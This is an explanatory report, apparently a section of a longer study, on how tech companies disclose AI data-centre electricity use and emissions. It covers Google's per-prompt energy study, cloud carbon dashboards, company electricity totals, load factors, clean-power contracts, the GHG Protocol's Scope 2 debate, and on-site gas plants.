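Soon after the study's release, Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor, and Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies the energy use of digital technology, criticised its method for calculating carbon emissions, according to Windows Central. Google used the market-based method, which gives a company credit for the clean electricity it buys. The researchers wanted the location-based method, which uses the average mix of electricity sources on the local grid.

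The choice between market-based and location-based accounting changes the emissions result by a factor of almost four. Google's 2024 averages were 94 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour under the market-based method and 345 grams under the location-based one. Using 0.24 Wh of electricity therefore produces 0.023 grams under the first method and 0.083 grams under the second. The study includes both averages, so readers can convert between the methods themselves, and the objection to the choice of method doesn't affect the energy figure.

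Ren also said that Google had not explained precisely how it arrived at the median prompt. The study describes the calculation but does not publish each model's energy per prompt or share of total prompts, so outsiders cannot reproduce the result.

Comparisons with other companies are difficult too. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh. Google's figure of 0.24 Wh is a median, and Elsworth and colleagues note that Altman did not explain what his figure included. The unit is also uncertain because, as Garland and Heneghan point out, a "query" can mean a single exchange or a whole conversation.

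Still, the study has an advantage over most outside estimates because Google metered the energy in production instead of estimating it, as Mytton stressed in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*. Google's 2026 environmental report repeated the 33-fold reduction, according to The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, which argued that growth in use outweighs such gains. The study also led Google to change what it tells cloud customers.

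### What cloud customers can see

Large cloud providers give each customer an estimate of the emissions from its cloud use for its own environmental reports. To produce these estimates, a provider has to divide the electricity used by shared machines among services and then among customers.

Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology* describes how Google divides power use and emissions among its services and products. Google records each machine's power use every hour. It assigns the power used for active work according to each internal service's CPU use, and idle power according to the computing resources set aside for each service. It assigns the power used by shared infrastructure according to usage, or according to internal costs where usage data are insufficient. Within a service, Google divides emissions among products partly by list price. If customers bought equal amounts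 of two products priced at $1 and $3 a unit, Google would assign three times the emissions to the $3 product, even if both used the same amount of electricity.

Google's tool has lines for AI services, including Vertex AI (a platform for building and running AI models), the Gemini API and Cloud TPU, according to Google Cloud. In September 2025 Google Cloud acknowledged that the tool did not fully reflect the method in the Gemini study. Starting with data for January 2026, Google Cloud assigned previously unallocated emissions from running AI models to the services responsible, mainly Vertex AI, and warned customers that their reported emissions would rise. A customer's reported emissions could therefore jump between December and January even if its use of Vertex AI stayed the same.

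Amazon's cloud emissions tool does not report AI separately. AWS launched the tool, called the Sustainability console, on 31 March 2026. It shows emissions by region and by service, with data going back to January 2022. AWS named three services in the breakdown: EC2 (computer rental), S3 (storage) and CloudFront (content delivery). EC2 covers both ordinary servers and machines with accelerators, so its total does not show how much of the emissions come from AI. "You can't break out AI yet, but it is part of the total bucket," Alexis Bateman, AWS's head of sustainability, told the trade publication Trellis (*Amazon opens up its cloud emissions data*, 2026).

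The console uses the same data and method as Amazon's older tool, but sustainability staff can now download the figures automatically and no longer need access to billing records. Amazon planned to retire the older tool on 30 June 2026, according to an AWS notice.

Microsoft also offers a carbon dashboard, which Trellis compared to Amazon's older tool. Trellis did not mention the dashboard having a separate breakdown for AI. When asked about future plans, a Microsoft spokesperson said only that the company continued to build tools for customers.

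| Company | Customer breakdown | Separate AI line |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Service, project and region | Yes, for several AI services |
| Amazon | Region and service | No, as of April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Dashboard similar to Amazon's older tool | None mentioned by Trellis |

Even Google's tool would not give an outsider the company's AI total, because each customer sees only its own share and the tool leaves out Google's own use of AI in search, advertising and the Gemini app. The customer reports mostly cover emissions, and no outside party has verified them. Google makes energy data available only to customers in a private preview.

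The methodology shows that Google already measures each machine's power use by the hour and links it to internal services. Google could therefore publish an estimate of its AI electricity use if it chose a rule for which computing counts as AI and was willing to disclose the figure.

### AI revenue and the figure Microsoft dropped

For about two years, Microsoft told investors how many percentage points of Azure's growth came from AI services. In the quarter that ended in March 2025, Azure grew 33%, and AI contributed 16 of those points. By October 2025, Microsoft had stopped disclosing AI's contribution, as Foley reported.

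The figure measured the increase in AI revenue as a share of all Azure revenue a year earlier:

**AI's contribution = yearly increase in AI revenue ÷ Azure revenue a year earlier**

Microsoft's figures for AI's contribution to Azure's growth allow a rough estimate of Azure's AI revenue. Microsoft put Azure's revenue at more than $75 billion in fiscal 2025, which implies about $14 billion in the March 2024 quarter. AI added 16 percentage points to growth over the following year, or about $2.2 billion in quarterly revenue. It had added 7 points the year before, on a base of about $10.7 billion, or another $0.7 billion. AI revenue in the March 2023 quarter was probably small, so the two increases suggest about $3 billion of AI revenue in the March 2025 quarter, or roughly 16% of Azure's total. Extending the estimate to later quarters would require new figures for AI's contribution.

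Azure's AI revenue would not have shown what share of Azure's electricity went to AI. Customers running AI applications may also pay for databases and storage that Microsoft counts as ordinary cloud services, and Microsoft earns no Azure revenue from training its own models.

Companies also report AI revenue as an annual run rate, which is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year. In January 2025 Microsoft said its AI business had passed a run rate of $13 billion, up 175% from a year earlier. That figure covered more than AI's contribution to Azure because it included software such as Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Amazon gave only a rough figure, saying in early 2025 that its cloud AI business had a multibillion-dollar run rate and triple-digit percentage growth.

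Neither Azure's revenue in dollars nor Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI replaces the dropped figure.

Converting a revenue run rate into capacity requires an assumed revenue per gigawatt. At CoreWeave's figure of about $9 billion a year, Microsoft's $13 billion run rate would correspond to 1.4 GW. Microsoft could have needed much less, because software subscriptions can earn more per unit of computing than chip rentals do. It could also have needed more, because its research and free products use accelerators too.

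## Electricity use in environmental reports

Google, Microsoft and Meta each publish their total electricity use every year. Unlike the gigawatt figures on earnings calls, these totals describe actual use over a fixed period, and an outside firm has reviewed them. They cover the whole company, with no separate figure for AI.

### What the reports contain

The most detailed reports have five kinds of information on power:

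- total electricity use, including offices;
- electricity use by data centres alone;
- average PUE;
- electricity use by site or city;
- a statement from an outside firm that has reviewed selected figures.

Google's and Meta's total electricity use is close to that of their data centres alone. Meta's offices used 2% of its electricity in 2024, according to Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025). Data centres used more than 97% of Google's electricity in 2025, according to New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*.

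At Google's PUE of 1.09, about 0.92 TWh of each terawatt-hour its data centres use goes to computing equipment. Google puts its overhead energy (cooling and losses) at 83% below the industry average, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*. That implies an industry average PUE of about 1.53, so Google can run roughly 40% more computing equipment per terawatt-hour than an average data centre.

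In Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), the accounting firm Deloitte gives limited assurance on the company's total for the latest year. Deloitte questioned staff, looked for implausible numbers, and checked the arithmetic, underlying records or data collection for a selection of figures. It did not review Microsoft's figures by location. Ernst & Young gave limited assurance on selected Meta figures, and Google's *Alphabet's 2026 (FY2025) Environmental Indicators Assurance Letter* (2026) also covers selected energy metrics.

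Microsoft estimates some of the electricity use it reports. Where it lacks direct data for a data centre, it multiplies the site's capacity in megawatts by a standard coefficient. It therefore has capacity figures for those sites, but does not publish them. Outsiders cannot use these estimates to work out how heavily Microsoft runs a site, because Microsoft calculated them by assuming a level of use.

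### The four companies compared

The table shows the latest figures.

| Company | Period | Total electricity | Growth | Data centres alone | PUE | Detail by location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2025 | 43.6 TWh | 35% | About 42.5 TWh | 1.09 | Clean-power share |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 37.0 TWh | 24% | 15.9 TWh (owned sites only) | 1.17 | Electricity and water, owned sites |
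| Meta | 2025 | 24.8 TWh | 35% | 18.1 TWh (2024) | 1.08 (2024) | Electricity and water, owned sites |
| Amazon | 2025 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Better than average, by its own account | None as of 2025 |

Google's data centres used 11.8 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, a rise of 38.4% according to S&P Global (2026). These figures imply that the data centres used about 42.5 TWh in 2025. The 39% in New Project Media's headline is the rounded rate for data centres. Google's company-wide use rose about 35%, from 32.2 TWh in 2024 (Le Goff, *Not greenwashing, but still…*, 2025). Google also reports figures by location, including the clean share of power at its Mesa, Arizona, site, which was 86% according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

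Microsoft's power usage effectiveness (PUE) comes from S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026), and Meta's 2025 total comes from TechRadar's *'The path forward is complex'*.

Microsoft reported using less electricity than Google partly because its reporting year ended six months earlier. If Microsoft's use kept growing by 24–35% a year, it used about 41–43 TWh in calendar 2025, close to Google's total.

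The three published totals add up to about 105 TWh, an average of 12 GW. That is a little over a fifth of the 485 TWh that the IEA estimates all data centres used in 2025.

### Amazon's missing total

Amazon does not publish how much electricity it uses. The closest figure it publishes is its emissions from purchased electricity, which rose 34% in 2025. Amazon attributed the increase to data centres and the electrification of its delivery network, according to *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom* (Holmberg, 2026).

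The 34% is a poor measure of growth in electricity use because emissions also depend on where the power comes from and how a company counts its clean-power contracts. In one year, Microsoft's electricity use rose 24% but its market-based emissions from purchased energy rose tenfold, mainly because it stopped using one type of clean-power certificate.

*Climate Divide Data Centers*, an outside study by Öko-Institut, estimates that Amazon's cloud business emits about 14 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, the most of any company it examined. At the average rate for Microsoft's local grids, about 325 grams per kilowatt-hour, that would correspond to about 43 TWh of electricity a year. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because Amazon's grids differ from Microsoft's and the estimate may include emissions from sources other than electricity.

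Amazon does not publish its total electricity use, and that total would include warehouses and electric delivery vans. Benn Caddy, an analyst at the research firm Canalys quoted by Futurism, pointed out in 2025 that Amazon's environmental reporting did not break out its cloud business. A forecaster would need a separate figure for data centres, such as the one Google publishes.

### De Vries-Gao's ranking

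Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, reviewed the four companies' latest reports in mid-2026 and ranked them on transparency alone. Meta came first, Google and Microsoft were in a "toss-up" for second, and Amazon came last, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test*.

The review assessed which energy and water figures each company disclosed, not how well it performed. Amazon reported the best water efficiency of the four but came last because it published the fewest metrics and left out its electricity use. Google published no company-wide figure for water efficiency, arguing that a global average hides local conditions. Only Meta published how much water was used to generate its electricity. De Vries-Gao calculated that this was about 24 times the amount its data centres consumed directly.

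Meta's first place was based on its 2025 report because it had not yet published the 2026 edition. Meta released the newer report on 19 November 2026, and it keeps the two features that most distinguished the 2025 edition. It still includes electricity use by site, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *AI-boomen får Meta att ompröva klimatmålen*, a Swedish report, and an estimate of the water used to generate Meta's electricity, according to Scripps News' *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (2026).

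The ranking is about environmental disclosure, so it gives weight to water figures, which are of little use for estimating computing capacity. If it counted only the figures that help with that estimate, Meta would probably still rank first, because it publishes several years of electricity use for each site and a separate line for leased data centres. Google would have a better claim to second place than Microsoft, whose report has no total for data centres.

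Kara Hurst, Amazon's chief sustainability officer, told Axios that all companies building data centres should disclose their environmental footprints, and that Amazon would like a single reporting standard. No such standard exists. Boris Gamazaychikov, co-founder of the advisory firm Sustainable AI Group, said the companies are reluctant to share more because they face competition and are publicly listed.

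### Electricity by location

Microsoft published electricity and water figures by data-centre location for the first time in its 2026 report. De Vries-Gao called this "a significant improvement in transparency". The 29 locations listed used a total of 15.9 TWh of electricity. Boydton, Virginia, used the most, at 3.1 TWh, an average of about 355 MW. Des Moines, Iowa, was second at 2.2 TWh.

Microsoft's Phoenix data centres withdrew about nine times as much water per unit of electricity as those in Boydton, which supports Google's objection to global averages.

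Each location in Microsoft's table is a metropolitan area, so its figure may cover several data centres. The listed data centres account for 56% of Microsoft's electricity use in North America, 36% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 13% in Asia.

Meta reports electricity use for individual data-centre sites over several years, which shows how slowly a new site comes into full use. Its site in DeKalb, Illinois, used 17 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 2022, 139 GWh in 2023 and 372 GWh in 2024, so its average draw rose from 2 MW to 42 MW. Use at its site in New Albany, Ohio, fell 34% from 2023 to 2024, and Meta did not explain why.

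### Leased and rented data centres

Each company decides which facilities to count in its electricity total. Microsoft and Meta both use "operational control", which means they count the facilities they run, whether or not they own them. Microsoft's total therefore includes data centres that it leases and operates, but its table of locations leaves them out.

The owned data centres in that table account for 43% of Microsoft's electricity. The other 57%, about 21 TWh, covers leased data centres, offices, equipment tests at new sites and a few small locations. Most of it probably goes to leased data centres, since offices use very little of Meta's electricity. The table therefore probably leaves out more than half of Microsoft's data-centre electricity, and that share could grow as the $329 billion of leases that had not started by June 2026 begin.

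Computing rented from a specialised AI cloud firm is different because that firm runs the servers. Under operational control, the electricity presumably belongs in the supplier's total. Suppose a company uses 20 TWh, all at data centres it owns, and then adds computers that use another 5 TWh. Under Microsoft's rules, the result depends on where they are:

| Location of the new computers | Company total | Owned data centres |
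|---|---|---|
| Its own data centre | 25 TWh | 25 TWh |
| A leased data centre that it operates | 25 TWh | 20 TWh |
| A supplier's data centre, with the servers rented | 20 TWh | 20 TWh |

The company adds the same amount of computing in all three cases, but its reported electricity use grows by 25% in the first two and not at all in the third. Microsoft rents from several such suppliers, so its reported 24% growth probably understates the growth in electricity used to run its services.

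Reported growth in electricity use can depend on whether a company counts leased data centres. At Meta, which reports these sites separately, their use rose from 1.1 TWh in 2022 to 3.1 TWh in 2024, or from 10% to 17% of the company's data-centre total. That total grew 62% over the two years, but would have grown 49% without the leased sites.

Some of the reported growth in electricity use at leased data centres may come from changes in accounting. In its 2023 figures, Meta began counting emissions from overhead electricity at leased data centres, such as electricity for cooling, under its own operations instead of its supply chain. Its reported electricity use at leased sites nearly doubled that year. If Meta made the same change to its electricity figures, part of that increase was not new use. Meta also lists shared data centres where it uses less than 100 GWh a year under "other" facilities,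 so a site can move out of that category as its use grows.

### From terawatt-hours to gigawatts

Microsoft's electricity use can be compared with Bloomberg's figure of about 12 GW for its total capacity in September 2026, which the company disputed. Both cover owned and leased data centres but not computing rented from specialised AI cloud firms. Dividing the year's electricity by the hours in a year gives the average power:

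**37,026 GWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 4.2 GW**

That is 35% of 12 GW, far below the load factor of 60–80% that Epoch AI uses. Most of the gap arises because the two figures are from different dates. Microsoft added about 3 GW in the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026, and perhaps another 1 GW in the months before and after. Subtracting that 4 GW from 12 GW leaves about 8 GW at the end of June 2025.

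Microsoft also added more than 2 GW of capacity during the reporting year, so it began the year with about 6 GW and averaged about 7 GW.

| Capacity used for comparison | Gigawatts | Implied load factor |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's total, September 2026 | 12 | 35% |
| Estimate for the end of June 2025 | 8 | 53% |
| Estimated average for the year to June 2025 | 7 | 60% |

The remaining gap of nearly 3 GW is about what one would expect from idle time, spare capacity and new buildings still filling with servers, as DeKalb did. A difference in what the figures cover could also contribute. If Bloomberg's 12 GW refers to IT load, for example, site capacity would be about 20% higher, and the implied load factor would fall to 50%.

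The same calculation can test other capacity estimates. Load factors of 60–80% would put Microsoft's capacity in September 2026 at about 10–12 GW. An estimate of 9 GW would be too low, because it would mean Microsoft averaged only 4 GW of capacity in the year to June 2025, less than the power it drew. An estimate of 20 GW would imply a load factor of 28%, which is hard to believe for a company short of capacity.

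Electricity use also provides a check on Nadella's statement in July 2025 that Microsoft had added more than 2 GW of capacity in 12 months. Microsoft's average draw rose by 0.8 GW over almost the same period, which is compatible with his figure. If Microsoft opened 2 GW evenly through the year and ran it at 60% load, the new capacity would add 0.6 GW to the year's average. Sites opened in the previous year, now running for a full 12 months, could account for the other 0.2 GW.

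### Using the figures in forecasts

The series of yearly figures is most useful to forecasters because each company's reporting method changes less from year to year than the wording of its earnings calls. The table shows annual growth in electricity use. Google's 2023 and 2024 rates come from RCR Wireless News' *Data center energy usage grew 44% in two years* (2025).

| Year | Google (data centres) | Microsoft (year to June) | Meta (company total) |
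|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17% | 30% | 33% |
| 2024 | 27% | 27% | 20% |
| 2025 | 38% | 24% | 35% |

The growth rate of Google's electricity use rose sharply, while Microsoft's fell each year. Microsoft's yearly increase still rose from 5.4 TWh to 7.2 TWh over the period, but from a larger base. Any move towards rented computing would also have kept some of its growth out of the reported total, so the lower rate does not mean that Microsoft was building less.

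In its 2025 report, Google said its data centres delivered more than six times as much computing power per unit of electricity as five years earlier, or about 43% more each year. If that pace continued in 2025, Google's total computing power would have roughly doubled, given the 38% rise in electricity use.

That total includes ordinary computing. In the same report, Google attributed its growing electricity use to Google Cloud, Search and YouTube as well as AI. Any estimate of how fast AI's use grew depends on the share of the 2024 total one assumes for AI. If the electricity Google used for everything except AI grew 10% in 2025, AI's use grew by about 120% assuming it made up a quarter of the 2024 total, or about 67% assuming it made up half.

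The figures are also old when published. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) came out on 30 June 2026 and covers January to December 2025, so its data were six to 18 months old at publication. Meta's were about 11 to 23 months old, and Microsoft's were 12 to 24. Microsoft's location table lists an average draw of 1.3 MW for Atlanta in the year to June 2025, but the company expected to add about 300 MW at its nearby East US 3 site in 2026. If Microsoft keeps to its current schedule, the servers it bought in the September 2026 quarter will not affect its published electricity use until mid-2028.

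## Clean-power agreements and how they are counted

Technology companies publish their electricity use and how many gigawatts of clean power they have contracted to buy. The clean-power totals add up the maximum output of power plants, some of them far from any data centre and some not yet built. These totals can exceed a company's entire data-centre capacity, and readers can easily mistake them for a measure of computing.

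### How the agreements work

A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract, often for 10 to 20 years, that guarantees a power plant's owner a price for its output. The guarantee helps the owner borrow the money to build the plant.

In a physical PPA, the company buys the electricity itself, usually at an agreed point on a grid that also serves its own sites. In a financial PPA, also called a virtual PPA, the plant's owner sells the electricity on the local market, and the owner and the company settle the difference between the market price and an agreed price. Suppose they agree on $40 per megawatt-hour (MWh). When the market price is $30, the company pays the owner $10 per MWh. When it is $55, the owner pays the company $15 per MWh. The owner receives $40 either way, and the company still buys power for its data centres from their local utilities, which may be on the other side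 of the country from the plant.

Both kinds of PPA usually also give the company the plant's renewable energy certificates, each a tradable record that a renewable plant generated one MWh. The owner can also sell certificates separately from any power contract, and traders call these "unbundled". *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization* (2025) explains that, under the accounting rules most companies follow, each certificate lets its holder report one MWh of its own consumption as free of emissions.

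A company that claims to run on clean power compares its certificates for the year with its electricity use that year. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) calls this annual matching and notes that the result does not depend on when or where the electricity is used. By this measure Google has matched 100% of its electricity since 2017, Meta since 2020 and Amazon since 2023.

### Converting generation into data centres

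A power plant's yearly output is calculated like a data centre's energy use, with the capacity factor in place of the load factor. A 1 GW solar farm with a capacity factor of 25% generates about 2.2 TWh a year. A 1 GW data centre with a load factor of 0.8 uses about 7 TWh, so matching its yearly use takes about 3.2 GW of solar. The table repeats the calculation for wind and nuclear power, using typical American capacity factors.

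| Source | Capacity factor | Yearly output of 1 GW | Capacity needed to match a 1 GW data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 25% | 2.2 TWh | 3.2 GW |
| Wind | 35% | 3.1 TWh | 2.3 GW |
| Nuclear | 92% | 8.1 TWh | 0.9 GW |

Even a 3.2 GW solar farm cannot supply the data centre at night. On an average day the farm generates 19.2 GWh, which equals the data centre's daily use. But if the farm generates for 12 hours, the data centre can use at most 9.6 GWh of that output as it is generated. Other customers use the rest, and the data centre draws its other 9.6 GWh from whatever plants are running after dark. The company can report a 100% match for the year although solar covered no more than half of its consumption hour by hour. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025), a study of Google's chips, similarly reports that buyers who match all of their yearly use with wind or solar may still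 depend on carbon-emitting grid power for over 50% of their demand.

Cleanview, which tracks data-centre and power projects, counts 25.6 GW of carbon-free power that Amazon has contracted in the United States, including 17.9 GW of solar, 4.4 GW of wind and 3.1 GW from two nuclear deals. At the capacity factors in the table, these contracts would generate about 78 TWh a year once every plant was running. That is enough to match the annual consumption of about 11 GW of data centres at a load factor of 0.8, less than half of the contracted capacity.

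### Location-based and market-based emissions

Companies report two emissions figures for the same electricity, and certificates make them very different. The location-based figure is calculated from local grids, and the market-based figure from the company's purchases. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which writes the most widely used rules for corporate emissions, has required both since 2015, according to its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). "Scope 2" means emissions from purchased electricity, heat, steam and cooling.

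The two methods can give very different results. Meta's documentation for Llama 3.3, a language model it released in December 2024, lists training emissions of 11,390 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by the location-based method and effectively zero by the market-based one. (Meta had given the same total for its Llama 3.1 models, so the figure probably describes the wider family rather than Llama 3.3 alone.) Both results cover the same computers using the same electricity from the same power plants, and Meta's certificates account for the whole difference.

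Only the larger figure helps an outsider estimate computing, because a figure of zero can't be converted back into electricity use. The American grid emits about 348 grams per kilowatt-hour on average, according to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026). At that rate, 11,390 tonnes corresponds to roughly 33 GWh, or less than 0.2% of the electricity Meta's data centres used in 2024.

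Company totals show the same problem. The table gives the change from 2020 to 2024, calculated from figures that Le Goff compiled.

| Company | Electricity use | Location-based emissions | Market-based emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Up 176% | Up 130% | Down 43% |
| Google | Up 112% | Up 92% | Up 216% |

Location-based emissions rose more slowly than electricity use because the average kilowatt-hour came from a cleaner grid in 2024 than in 2020. When a company does not publish its total electricity use, as is the case with Amazon, growth in these emissions gives a usable but slightly low estimate of growth in consumption. Market-based emissions fell at one company and tripled at the other while both were expanding fast.

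Neither method handles on-site power plants well. A grid average does not include a gas turbine that feeds a data centre directly. If the company owns the turbine, the emissions normally count as direct emissions under Scope 1, not in its electricity figures. If a supplier owns it, the emissions belong in market-based Scope 2, but *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* points out that no convention exists for passing them on to the customers who rent the computing. A company that moved from grid power to its own turbines could therefore report lower electricity emissions while burning more gas.

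Some analysts count in a third way, by asking which plants would generate more to meet new demand. Better Data Center Project, a group that studies pollution from data centres, used this method to estimate that Anthropic's contracted American sites would get about 87% of their power from gas and 11% from coal in 2028. Those shares depend largely on the assumption that existing wind and solar farms already sell all they can generate, so they can't supply new demand unless the buyer pays for new farms. As of November 2026, the group had found no commitment by Anthropic to do so in the United States.

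### Matching by the hour or by the year

Under yearly matching, the 3.2 GW solar farm covers all of the data centre's electricity use, wherever the farm is within a broad market. Under hourly matching, it covers at most half, and only if its power could plausibly reach the data centre. Covering the rest would take batteries, wind or nuclear power, usually at extra cost. Companies, researchers and environmental groups disagree about whether a company should have to pay that cost before it can report zero emissions.

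The July 2026 meeting summary in GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026) identifies two positions on stricter rules. Supporters hold a "Three Pillars" theory, under which clean purchases should match consumption in time and place and come from additional plants, so that demand for clean claims finances power the grid would otherwise lack. In their view, yearly matching lets a company claim solar power at midnight and take credit for wind and solar farms that developers would have built anyway. Hourly rules would reward storage, nuclear and geothermal plants, which can supply power when solar cannot.

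Google has pressed for this change. Since 2019 it has kept a separate set of accounts that counts only clean power from the same grid and hour as its electricity use. By November 2026 it was expanding its use of certificates that record the hour of generation, according to *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026).

Defenders of yearly matching argue that simple rules with wide boundaries keep many buyers in the market, and that these buyers' money builds renewable plants wherever they are cheapest. The board calls this the "Market Expansion" theory. Many respondents to the protocol's consultation added that the market-based method records what a company buys, not what it physically uses, so it needs no link between a plant and a data centre. In pv magazine's *Keeping the GHG Protocol an engine of corporate PPA growth* (2026), Mike Nolan of Schneider Electric, which advises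 companies on buying energy, said that much of the United States and the world could not yet support hourly tracking. He said most of his clients also lack the staff and software for it.

Amazon was among more than 60 companies that asked the protocol in April 2026 to make some of the stricter rules optional, according to Insurance Journal (2026). ACORE (2026), an American renewable-energy association, also wants hourly matching to be optional ("may" rather than "shall"). Meta still prefers plants on the same grid as its data centres, but its head of clean energy, Amanda Yang, said rapid growth had made it focus on matching its worldwide yearly total, according to Platts' *ET Highlights* (2026).

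One objection to both rules is that they treat every clean megawatt-hour as equal, although a solar farm on a coal-heavy grid avoids far more carbon than one on a grid that already has plenty of solar power at noon. Gavin McCormick, who runs the nonprofit WattTime, told Trellis that crediting companies for the emissions they avoid would be cheaper than hourly matching and do more good. But this approach would also tie a company's accounts less closely to the electricity its data centres use, since the company could earn credit on a grid where it has no computers.

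*Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* cites several academic studies that found each purchase has less impact under yearly matching than under hourly matching. Those findings do not show how many companies would stop buying clean power if the rules became stricter, which is the main fear of those who defend yearly matching. That fear is more justified for a mid-sized manufacturer than for a hyperscaler. Nolan himself said that large technology companies have the energy teams to cope, and the protocol's proposal would exempt organisations below a size threshold.

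### Where the revision stands

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol held a public consultation on its proposal from October 2025 to January 2026. The proposal kept both emissions methods but would have required large organisations to match their clean-power claims by the hour and to buy power that could plausibly reach them. A "legacy clause" would have protected existing long-term contracts.

Support for hourly matching was low among the nearly 1,100 responses, which came from 56 countries. According to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*, only 22% of all respondents and 12% of businesses strongly favoured it. Nonprofits and academics were about evenly split. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of respondents, so the results do not measure general opinion.

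In an informal poll in July 2026, a large majority of the protocol's standards board supported, in principle, developing two market-based figures, one for each theory, with different claims attached to each. The board has not yet adopted the idea or decided whether companies would have to report both figures, could choose between them, or would have to report one and could add the other. If both became mandatory, readers could compare a company's yearly match with its hourly match for the first time.

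The final rules have also been delayed. In May, pv magazine expected them by early 2027. The protocol is now merging its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and GHG Protocol (2026) schedules another consultation for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for the last quarter of 2028. Companies can keep matching annually until then.

Some hourly figures may appear sooner. New requirements from the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate goals, will make major electricity users disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026). Hourly matching itself remains optional for now.

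### Nuclear, solar and gas deals

The table lists some of the largest arrangements. Amazon's capacities come from Cleanview. The other terms and the Susquehanna date come from the parties' announcements and regulatory filings from 2024 to early 2026, and some dates may have changed since.

| Company | Arrangement | Capacity | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Susquehanna nuclear plant, Pennsylvania | 1.92 GW | Full supply by 2032 |
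| Amazon | Comanche Peak nuclear plant, Texas | 1.2 GW | Not given |
| Amazon | Solar contracts across the United States | 17.9 GW | Various |
| Amazon | GW Ranch gas plant, Texas | 7.65 GW | Not given |
| Microsoft | Restart of a Three Mile Island reactor, Pennsylvania | 0.84 GW | 2028 |
| Microsoft | Renewable projects from Brookfield, United States and Europe | 10.5 GW | 2026–2030 |
| Google | Restart of the Duane Arnold nuclear plant, Iowa | 0.62 GW | Early 2029 |
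| Google | Small reactors from Kairos Power | 0.5 GW | 2030–2035 |
| Google | Solar farms from TotalEnergies, Texas | 1 GW | Not given |
| Google | Gas plant with carbon capture, Illinois | 0.4 GW | Early 2030 |
| Meta | Clinton nuclear plant, Illinois | 1.12 GW | June 2027 |
| Meta | Three gas plants for its Louisiana site | 2.26 GW | 2028–2029 |
| Oracle | Gas generators from VoltaGrid | 2.3 GW | Not given |

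Oracle has disclosed the least about clean power. Its chairman, Larry Ellison, said in 2024 that the company had building permits for three small nuclear reactors to power a data centre of more than a gigawatt, but he did not name a supplier or give a date.

Several of the nuclear deals add little or no generation. Susquehanna, Comanche Peak and Clinton were already supplying the grid when the companies signed, so other customers will have to get that power elsewhere. The two restarts add supply, and the small reactors will too if Kairos builds them.

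Companies often pair a gas plant near the data centre with solar farms somewhere else. Webber (2026) reported in *Big tech was embracing clean energy and turning a corner* that Microsoft's data centre in Wisconsin will draw on two new gas plants and Meta's in Louisiana on three, while each company pays for solar elsewhere in the same state. Under yearly matching, the solar certificates can bring a company's market-based emissions figure down to zero even though the gas plants run through the night.

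Besides Amazon's 25.6 GW of carbon-free power, Cleanview found eight new gas plants, totaling 17.5 GW, that utilities and independent producers are building to serve the company. For about 15 years Amazon had bought ordinary utility service and matched it with renewable PPAs. That approach stopped working when utilities in Virginia, Ohio and Oregon ran short of power within two years of each other. The capacity figure does not show how much gas the plants will burn. At a capacity factor of 80%, they would generate about 123 TWh a year, well above the output of all the carbon-free contracts, but at 20% only 31 TWh.

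Trackers disagree on which company is the largest buyer of clean power in the United States. Cleanview ranks Amazon first. Platts, using data from S&P Global Energy, ranks Meta first, with nearly 30 GW in the country out of 32.2 GW worldwide at the end of September 2026. Timing could explain the difference, because Meta signed for 10.6 GW of its total in 2026, and a count from earlier in the year could have placed it behind Amazon. The trackers may also differ on which contracts qualify.

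### Gas plants for data centres' own supply

A growing number of developers plan to generate power on site, or "behind the meter", instead of waiting for a grid connection. Connecting a large data centre can take seven years, according to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, and a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity can earn $10–12 billion a year. A developer can therefore afford inefficient and expensive generators if the equipment arrives early. Meta's site in El Paso, Texas, will use more than 800 small mobile turbines, according to Truthout's *Data Center Boom Is Fueling an Expansion of Natural Gas Projects*.

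Better Data Center Project and the environmental law group Earthjustice counted 177 GW of gas capacity planned for data centres' own supply as of October 2026. They expected that by 2032 renewables would provide less than 20% of the energy from current proposals for such supply. Other trackers gave different totals.

| Tracker and date | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Better Data Center Project and Earthjustice, October 2026 | Gas planned for data centres' own supply | 177 GW |
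| BloombergNEF, November 2026 | Gas proposed alongside data centres worldwide | 181 GW, of which 165 GW in the United States |
| Cleanview, October 2026 | On-site gas at American data centres | More than 115 GW |
| Cleanview, August 2026 | On-site generation of all kinds at about 60 planned data centres | 97 GW |

The figures from BloombergNEF, an energy research company, come from EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026), which stresses that they are not a forecast of construction. Cleanview's October figures come from Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), and its August figures come from Khaleej Times' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026).

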